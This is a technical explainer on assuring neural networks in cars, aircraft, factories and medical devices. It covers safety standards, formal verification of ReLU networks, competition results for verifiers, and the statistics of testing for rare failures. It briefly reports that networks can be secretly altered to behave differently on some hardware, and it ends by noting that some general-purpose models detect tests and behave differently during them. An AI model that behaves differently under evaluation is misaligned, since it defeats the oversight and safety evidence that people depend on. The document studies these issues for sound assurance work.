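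To address the construction worker case under this document, the developers would need a data requirement that covers work clothes, enough new figures to meet it, and an argument that the new set is sufficient. They could reuse much of their AMLAS case. Like ISO 21448, the document has no clause that would rule out a miss rate of 7% as too high.

**UL 4600**, an American standard first published in 2020, is for products that operate without a human driver. It would not normally apply to SMIRK, which assists a driver. But if a company put the same detector in a driverless shuttle, it could no longer argue that an attentive driver might still brake, so the 7% limit would need a new justification.

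UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and its interaction with people nearby. The standard lists many topics, and the case must address each one or explain why it was left out, which makes developers less likely to forget one. An assessor independent of the developers then checks the case. The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular technology.

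All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Carmakers must also satisfy vehicle regulations, which do set numerical limits. UN Regulation No. 152, which the EU applies to new cars, limits the speed at which a car may hit a pedestrian dummy in specified track tests. SMIRK's system tests were more lenient, since the car only had to start braking. Track tests with a few dummies give little evidence of how a car would respond to road workers at dusk.

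### Factories and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, predates modern neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps to fill that gap. It is a technical report, so it contains information and no requirements. iTeh Standards lists its publication date as January 2024 and describes the three situations it covers. They are easiest to see on a robot arm in a factory:

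- AI performs the safety function. A neural network watches a camera and stops the arm when a person comes close.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. A network moves the arm, and a light curtain cuts the power if anyone reaches in.
- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function. A model writes the code for the light curtain, and the finished product contains no AI.

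The second arrangement is by far the easiest to assure. If the light curtain works regardless of what the network does, engineers can apply IEC 61508 to the curtain and need to prove much less about the network. This is hard to do in a car, because no simple sensor can tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first. In the second, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods. Nobody yet knows of adequate methods for the third. Unlike aviation's grades, which depend on how much harm a failure would do, these classes depend on how well engineers can assure the technology.

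A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this material into requirements that companies can comply with. These will be in Part 1, according to the German standards body DIN, and companies will use them together with existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance (BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes its scope), and Part 3 will give examples. The series is still in draft. The comment period for Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

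ISO 14971 is a risk-management standard for medical devices. BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide from 2023, explains how to apply it to machine learning. The guide leaves the process unchanged but lists additional hazards that a manufacturer might overlook, such as biased data, users who trust a system too much, and models that change after release.

For MITRE's hospital robot, it would direct the team to ask whether the camera measures a pulse equally well on dark and light skin, and whether nurses would stop checking its readings. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to define how much risk is acceptable but does not set the level. The manufacturer also weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit, which a maker of car brakes has less room to do. A regulator or notified body then reviews the result.

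### A contrast from banking

In 2026 the supervisor of US national banks issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework's 16 components include permitted uses, testing, suppliers and internal audit. It concentrates on generative models and agents, and separate guidance covers older kinds of model.

Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. These matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. EASA also considers severity and authority, but uses them to decide which systems it will accept. The banking framework excludes no type of model, and its risk tiers are only illustrative.

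An aviation authority approves a product before it flies, whereas a bank examiner reviews how well a bank controls the systems it chooses to use. A bank can often reverse a wrong payment or reconsider a loan, so it makes some sense to tolerate errors and concentrate on catching them. This reasoning is weaker when a customer loses a house after a wrongly refused loan, and it would not work for an aircraft.

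### Who sets the number

Most of the firm limits in these rules apply to a whole system or are yes-or-no conditions. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must not occur more than about once in a billion flight hours. UN Regulation No. 152 limits the impact speed of a complete car. EASA prohibits any overlap between training and test images in safety-related uses and, for now, any learned components at levels A or B.

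None of the documents sets a maximum miss rate for a neural network. The applicant derives one from the system's safety target and has to persuade a reviewer that it is strict enough. A single limit for all systems would be hard to set, since a 7% miss rate per image could be harmless in a system that checks 50 images before acting and deadly in one that checks only one. The quality of the decision therefore depends heavily on who reviews the derivation, which for most of the voluntary standards may be only the manufacturer.

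| Document and status | Unit assessed | How rigour is graded | Argument required? | Evidence accepted | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper (guidance) and NPA 2025-07 (proposed rules) | Learned component within an aviation system | Severity of failure and authority of the AI | No single assurance case; the applicant answers each objective | Data records, training records, tests, error bounds and safety assessment | EASA or another aviation authority |
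| FAA roadmap (strategy) | System in one application | Severity of failure | No; the applicant and the FAA agree on how to show compliance | Design, data and test results for the installed model | FAA |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Learned component with its data processing | Severity of failure, up to level C | No single assurance case; the applicant answers each objective | Records and tests from each stage of development | Aviation authority, if it recognises the standard |
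| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Vehicle function | Developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Yes, before release | Analysis of triggering conditions, simulation, track and road tests | Manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | AI system within a vehicle | Safety requirements passed down from the vehicle | Yes | Data analysis, tests, error analysis and monitoring | Manufacturer |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Whole autonomous product | Developer's justification, checked against required topics | Yes, a full safety case | Any evidence that supports the claims, including field data | Manufacturer, after independent assessment |
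| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (information only) and TS 22440 (draft) | Safety function that uses AI, or guards or is designed by it | Role of the AI and how well existing methods can assure it | Not in TR 5469 | Methods from existing safety standards, with additions for AI | Depends on the safety standard used alongside |
| BS/AAMI 34971 (voluntary guide) | Medical device | Severity and probability of harm | No assurance case; a risk-management file | Risk analysis, tests and clinical data | Medical regulator or notified body |
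| US bank examination framework (supervisory guidance) | Bank's controls over each use of AI | Consequences, authority and human oversight | No | Policies, tests, monitoring and audit records | Bank, with later review by examiners |

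## Proving properties of neural networks

Most of the evidence that these standards accept comes from tests, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. A program that searches for such proofs is a *verifier*. It needs a trained network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and it tries to prove that

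for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

If the statement is false, the verifier may find a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, X could be all situations in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y could be every output except "clear of conflict".

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Verifiers mostly deal with networks built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with one input x and the output

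y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

The task is to prove that y is positive for every x from 0 to 1.

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which works out the range of each part in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it takes the first term at x = 0 and the second at x = 1, although x must have the same value in both.

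*Branch and bound* splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates the bounds again:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second term is always zero, so y is at least 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.1.

Every x falls in one of the halves, so this is a proof. The bound for the upper half is still loose, since y is always 0.6 there, but it is good enough.

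A better bound makes the split unnecessary. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5x. So y is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Linear bounds like these avoid the impossible combination because they are written in terms of x. The most successful verifiers calculate them on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose.

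Exact methods treat each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. A satisfiability solver looks for an x that makes y zero or less under each setting of the switches. With both on, y is 0.6. With only the first on, y is x + 0.1, which could be zero or less only if x were negative. With both off, x must be 0 and y is 0.1. The remaining setting is impossible, because x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. No setting gives a counterexample, so the property holds. *Mixed-integer programming* represents each switch as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and an optimiser then finds the smallest possible y, which is 0.1.

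### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete. Interval bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the −0.4 shows. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none, roughly as testing does, is complete but unsound. Soundness matters more for safety because a wrong "true" could put a dangerous system on the road, while an "unknown" only means the team must look for other evidence. Even a method that is complete in theory may run out of time.

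### ACAS Xu and the hardness result

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the field well known. An early version of ACAS Xu chose its advice from a table that took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft.

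Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues avoided checking most of them. Their solver let values temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repaired them, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs failed. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

They checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft held for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total.

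Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The networks had learned to prefer repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. The verifier's results were correct, but the property was specified wrongly.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This is because a network can represent any logic puzzle made of "and", "or" and "not". For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) acts as an "or", since it equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

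This result concerns the worst case. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved them all.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of this annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen verifiers took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

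The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from a single set with very small networks, and without that set its share was 91%. Its results on seven of the 24 sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
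| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

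Verifiers have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Three solved all 186 problems, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them.

For the image classifiers, the property is that small changes to the pixels do not change the network's answer. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winning verifier solved every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on 77 of 200 problems for transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs probably stay on or stay off, while transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit of formal proof at "a few thousand neurons", which is therefore too low for properties that cover only a small set of inputs.

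These percentages do not predict how often a carmaker's proofs would succeed, because the people who proposed the problems chose which ones to include. For the transformers, they excluded images that a simple method could already verify and images for which they had found a counterexample.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One classifier in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. It correctly labels 57% of unaltered test images of everyday things such as cars and cats, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. A verifier can prove that this classifier's answer stays correct under every change within the 8-step limit for only 35% of the images.

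### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one.

A counterexample can be checked easily by running the network on it, but a report that a property holds is much harder to check. The organisers normally discover that such a report is wrong only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks, though no other verifier managed more than 123. ACT may be much better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The results don't settle this because the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, and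 they warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Some sets address this problem by including properties whose answers the proposers already know. A more thorough remedy is to make each verifier write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. An assessor who reads "formally verified" in an assurance case should therefore ask which program produced the proof and whether anything independent has checked it.

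### From real numbers to the deployed computer

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so the order of the additions affects the result. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

Rounding can make the verifier's result wrong as well as change the network's output. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020) later showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can invalidate verifiers' guarantees in practice.

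Szász and colleagues found that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves properties of the ideal network, not the one that runs. They tested eight well-known verifiers on networks they had altered to behave differently on different computers, and none of the verifiers caught every altered network. One of these networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly on some set-ups and 0.11% on others.

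How much this matters depends on who supplied the network. In the worked example, y is at least 0.1, so rounding errors of around 10^-16 cannot make it negative. A carmaker that trained its own network could ask for proofs with a comfortable margin. A margin would not protect a carmaker that bought its network from a dishonest supplier, because the supplier can make the hidden change in behaviour as large as it likes. Szász and colleagues suggest using computers that always do the operations in the same order, with a verifier that follows that order exactly. They offer no verifier that is sound for computers whose order varies.

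The competition has also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, it accepted counterexamples that broke a property's limits only slightly, so one verifier could prove a property and another disprove it, with both marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points but no longer counts against another verifier's proof.

More ordinary mistakes can also mean that a proof doesn't apply to the product. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that developers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it. If the conversion treats the edges of an image differently, for example, the proof may apply to a different network from the one in use. TorchLean reduces this risk by defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run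 the network and to check the verifier's results. The proof doesn't cover the fast code for graphics processors, so developers still have to trust or test that code.

### The specification gap

Everything so far assumes that someone can write down X and Y. This is easy for robustness to small changes, which is largely why researchers study it so much. For a photograph that the network classifies correctly, X is the set of images whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε, and Y is the set of outputs that give the same class. The vision-transformer problems use an ε of 1/255, or one step of brightness.

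Imperceptible changes to an image can fool a network, so such a proof rules out a real danger, but only for images very close to one photograph. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robust network can also be wrong. One that reported a pedestrian in every image would be perfectly robust but wrong about every image without a pedestrian.

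The competition problems closest to pedestrian detection use a small version of YOLO, a common object detector. The property to prove is that, after any small change to an image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of the 72 problems. A carmaker could use such a proof as evidence about missed pedestrians in images close to the chosen ones. The proof would not cover ghost braking, because the property allows any number of boxes around things that are not there.

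The property "detects every pedestrian" has no precisely defined set of inputs X, because nobody can state exactly which images contain a pedestrian. A rule that did so would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and if it ran fast enough, developers could install it in the car instead of the network.

The gap is smaller for networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, because engineers can put limits on those inputs and a proof can cover most of what they care about. The inputs to ACAS Xu, for example, are distances, angles and speeds. Another example is a network from Collins Aerospace that estimates how long an aircraft part will last. One of its properties is that certain sensor readings must give an estimate within a certain range. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems for these networks.

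### Proofs that include a model of the sensor

Developers can narrow the gap for cameras by describing how images are produced. Suppose a program g draws the road from a state s, such as the pedestrian's position, and a few numbers z that control the light and background. They can then try to prove that the network detects the pedestrian in g(s, z) for every s and z within set ranges. They don't have to specify which images contain a pedestrian, because the program puts one in each image it draws.

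Ladner and colleagues describe a set of verification problems for an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. One network generates the camera's view, and a second uses that view to steer. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. The property to be proved is that the steering stays close to the output of a simple formula. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

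These proofs cover every image that the first network can draw, but no others. If no choice of the two numbers makes it draw snow on the taxiway, the proof does not apply when it snows. SMIRK's developers could prove something about every view their simulator can draw of its eight human figures, but the proof would not extend to a ninth figure. Developers still have to collect real images and compare them with the drawn ones to find out how well the drawn ones represent them, so part of the argument depends on statistics.

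*Closed-loop verification* extends the proof from a single decision to the motion that follows. The network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. A verifier can start with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculate a set that is certain to contain the vehicle a moment later, and repeat this until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of these sets includes a collision, the manoeuvre is safe. But each set has to be slightly too large to guarantee that it contains the vehicle, and the excess can grow until the verifier cannot rule out a collision that would never happen.

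Another method looks for a region of safe states that the vehicle can never leave, so the verifier doesn't have to trace the vehicle's motion step by step. The competition has 12 problems of this type, each using two to six numbers to describe the state. Several verifiers solved all 12, proving six and disproving six. Six numbers can describe a simple vehicle, but a street with 20 people on it would require more.

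The laws of motion used in these proofs are also models. In one set of problems about a small drone, the physics is a neural network trained to imitate a drone. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and disproved the other 12, but all 80 concern the network's model of the drone, not a real drone.

### A simple monitor with a fallback

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and add a simple *monitor* that watches the system and switches control to a basic fallback controller before the network can cause harm. A light curtain protects people in a similar way by stopping a factory robot when someone gets too close. The engineers then have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the fallback controller keeps the system safe after the switch.

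For example, a network might steer a warehouse cart at up to 2 metres per second. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, the brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, and the whole system takes 0.2 seconds to react. The cart travels 0.4 metres before it starts to brake and 1 metre while braking, for a total of 1.4 metres. If the monitor brakes whenever anything is within 1.4 metres, the cart never drives into a stationary object, whatever the network does, so the developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

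The proof depends on assumptions, but they are easy to identify. A person walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the monitor would have to act at 3.2 metres. The proof also assumes that the scanner detects everything that matters and that the brakes work on a wet floor.

This arrangement suits the cart because stopping is nearly always safe, and stopping for a cardboard box delays it only briefly. A car's monitor would also have to avoid ghost braking, so it would need to recognise pedestrians itself. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, is another learned component. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback must keep it flying.

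### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using proofs of this general kind to make AI safe. A system would need three components: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of absolute proof.

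The warehouse cart fits this description. Its world model is the braking calculation, its specification is that it must not hit anything, and its proof takes a few lines. The programme's supporters can also point out that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification, and that developers can assume the worst case where they are unsure.

In complicated settings, the world model is the weakest component. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of a serious accident is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall probability could then be as high as about 1%, and improving the proof would hardly change it. To lower it, the developers would have to reduce their doubt about the model through observation and experiment.

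Experience with ordinary software suggests how much work it can take to model a system's environment. According to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), the developers of a tool that checks device drivers spent decades building and maintaining accurate models of the surrounding operating system, even though people had written that system and could read its code. There is no such code for the roads a car drives on. Assuming the worst does not solve the problem either, because a car that allowed for every possible movement of every pedestrian would never drive past one.

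The specification is also harder to write for a general-purpose system than for a cart. "Do not hit anything" can be stated in terms of distances, but "do not give harmful medical advice", like "detect every pedestrian", is hard to state in measurable terms. One set of competition problems works around this by representing each sentence as 30 numbers and drawing a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of it. A verifier can prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label, but nobody has proved that every way of asking the question falls inside the box.

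In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that instead of deploying powerful neural networks, developers could have them write ordinary programs, along with proofs that the programs are correct. Tegmark reports success rates of 27%, 44% and 82% in three programming languages that support such proofs, and expects these rates to rise quickly. This is a good plan for a messaging app, one of the projects that Tegmark's colleagues are verifying, but it cannot yet replace a pedestrian detector because of the specification gap.

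### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs used to be rare in industry, partly because few people could write them. *Neuro-Formal Verification* notes that AI coding agents are unexpectedly good at writing code and proofs in the specialised languages that require both. A company that could previously verify only its most critical few hundred lines of code may soon be able to verify much more.

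AI wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to produce it in two months. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. An older verifier that the same researchers helped to develop, nnenum, solved 1,378 and had 58 answers marked as wrong, though the comparison is a little unfair because nnenum does not use a graphics processor. Vibecheck's test results are impressive, but nobody has proved that it is sound.

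A small program checks every step of a proof in Lean, so the reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a mathematician or a language model. This is a major advantage over an assurance case written by a language model, which people still have to review.

However, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, explains that a judge still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original text. Suppose a carmaker asks an AI to prove that its detector finds pedestrians in all weathers. The AI might define "all weathers" by the stop-sign detector's list of conditions, which omits falling snow, and produce a valid proof. Lean would accept it, so somebody would have to notice the omission.

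AI may also help with that by suggesting conditions that the definition omits or by building more realistic simulators. People can check these suggestions only against the real world, because there is no formal statement to compare them with.

Making proofs easier to produce will therefore help most with the parts of a system that engineers can already specify. In SMIRK, these include the time-to-collision calculation, the rule that turns the network's outputs into a decision to brake, and the conversion of the trained network to run on the car's computer. A proof could even establish that the car brakes in time whenever the network detects the pedestrian in enough frames. The developers still have to count the network's mistakes to find out how often it detects pedestrians in enough frames on real roads.

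## What testing can show about rare failures

Common failures are easy to measure. A team that tests a detector on 1,000 pedestrians will soon find out whether it misses 7% of them. But safety often depends on much rarer failures, and a test may end before one happens. The team then has to work out what it can conclude from seeing no failures.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the team needs a test that a detector with failure probability p would pass at most 5% of the time:

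(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the limit is one failure per billion hours, the team needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years.

The 95% measures how reliably the test rejects bad detectors. It is not the probability that this detector is good, which also depends on what the team knew before the test.

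If the team allows one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the left side of the formula, which raises the required number of tests to about 4.7/p.

| Failures seen | Trials needed | For 1 in 10,000 | For one per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30,000 | 3.0 billion hours |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47,000 | 4.7 billion hours |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63,000 | 6.3 billion hours |

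The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,000 whenever it sees one failure, it has about a 7.6% chance, rather than 5%, of passing a detector that fails once in 10,000 trials. A detector that fails half as often as the limit allows can also easily fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

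### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, applied this kind of calculation to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, it must average about 10 billion hours between failures. A laboratory running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

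Butler and Finelli also examined *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability was 98% per input after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The figures for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

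The difficulty of finding rare failures through testing depends on how often a system makes decisions. If a system made one decision a day, and a computer could test each decision in a tenth of a second, testers could expect the first failure after 1.3 years. But a flight controller may process ten inputs a second, and a pedestrian detector also makes decisions frequently.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all the evidence supports stronger claims, but that these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Some engineers have used this argument to defend aviation's software standard. They say regulators are right not to demand a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours, because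 nobody can provide one. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue instead that if the calculation gives little ground for confidence, people should know that before they decide whether to accept the system, set a looser limit or do without it.

They also say they have not set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can measure it, a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

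### Driverless cars and their mileage

Cars have a less demanding benchmark than aircraft. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The 3/p rule gives the same figure.

A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, which makes the task harder. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

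In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Jones (2025) asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before release, and here the company would have to put 100,000 cars on the road before knowing how safe they were.

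The American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the national rate they used, there would be about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

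| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with an injury or an airbag deployment | Those that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards areas where Waymo drives most | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, unweighted |
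| Main result | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths | 68% fewer crashes (95% interval: 60% to 75% fewer) |
| Pedestrians | 7 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 93 | 1 crash, or 76% fewer (95% interval: 97% fewer to 69% more) |

Waymo's 95% reduction corresponds to about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where the benchmark predicts 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between roughly 85% and 99%. Low mileage limits what the pedestrian results can show. With only one pedestrian crash, Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than people at avoiding pedestrians.

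The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars spend most of their time. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the gap is large. If the IIHS estimate included the same correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's own rate in the city would still be about 64% below it, compared with the 90% that Waymo reports.

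Injuries are hard to compare because driverless cars often carry nobody who could be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared serious crashes involving several companies' driverless cars with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is a good reply because empty cars don't lower that count.

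Another objection is that the benchmark includes people driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer crashes than human drivers in the places where it operates. It reveals little about other companies, most of which do not publish their driverless mileage. It also covers whole cars, so it does not provide a miss rate for Waymo's pedestrian detector. The miles were driven after release. Waymo uses a safety case and other tests to decide whether new software is ready, then uses the crash record to check that process.

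### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The 3/p rule assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same and that somebody can reliably recognise a failure. Learned components make each of these assumptions harder to meet.

Consecutive video frames look alike, so they are not independent trials. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames make up only 50 minutes of video. If the video shows 100 pedestrians, the team has something closer to 100 trials, and a perfect score supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3%, not 0.01%. SMIRK's verification data contained more than 200,000 images of people but only three different human figures. A fleet has a similar problem because all its cars may run the same network. If a new style of road sign confuses one car, it will probably confuse the others.

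Tests also have to contain the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose 1% of a detector's encounters are of a kind missing from the test, and it fails in 5% of those. Those encounters alone cause five failures per 10,000 encounters overall, five times the limit that 30,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its mileage cannot show how its cars would perform in a snowy winter. Some general-purpose models can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

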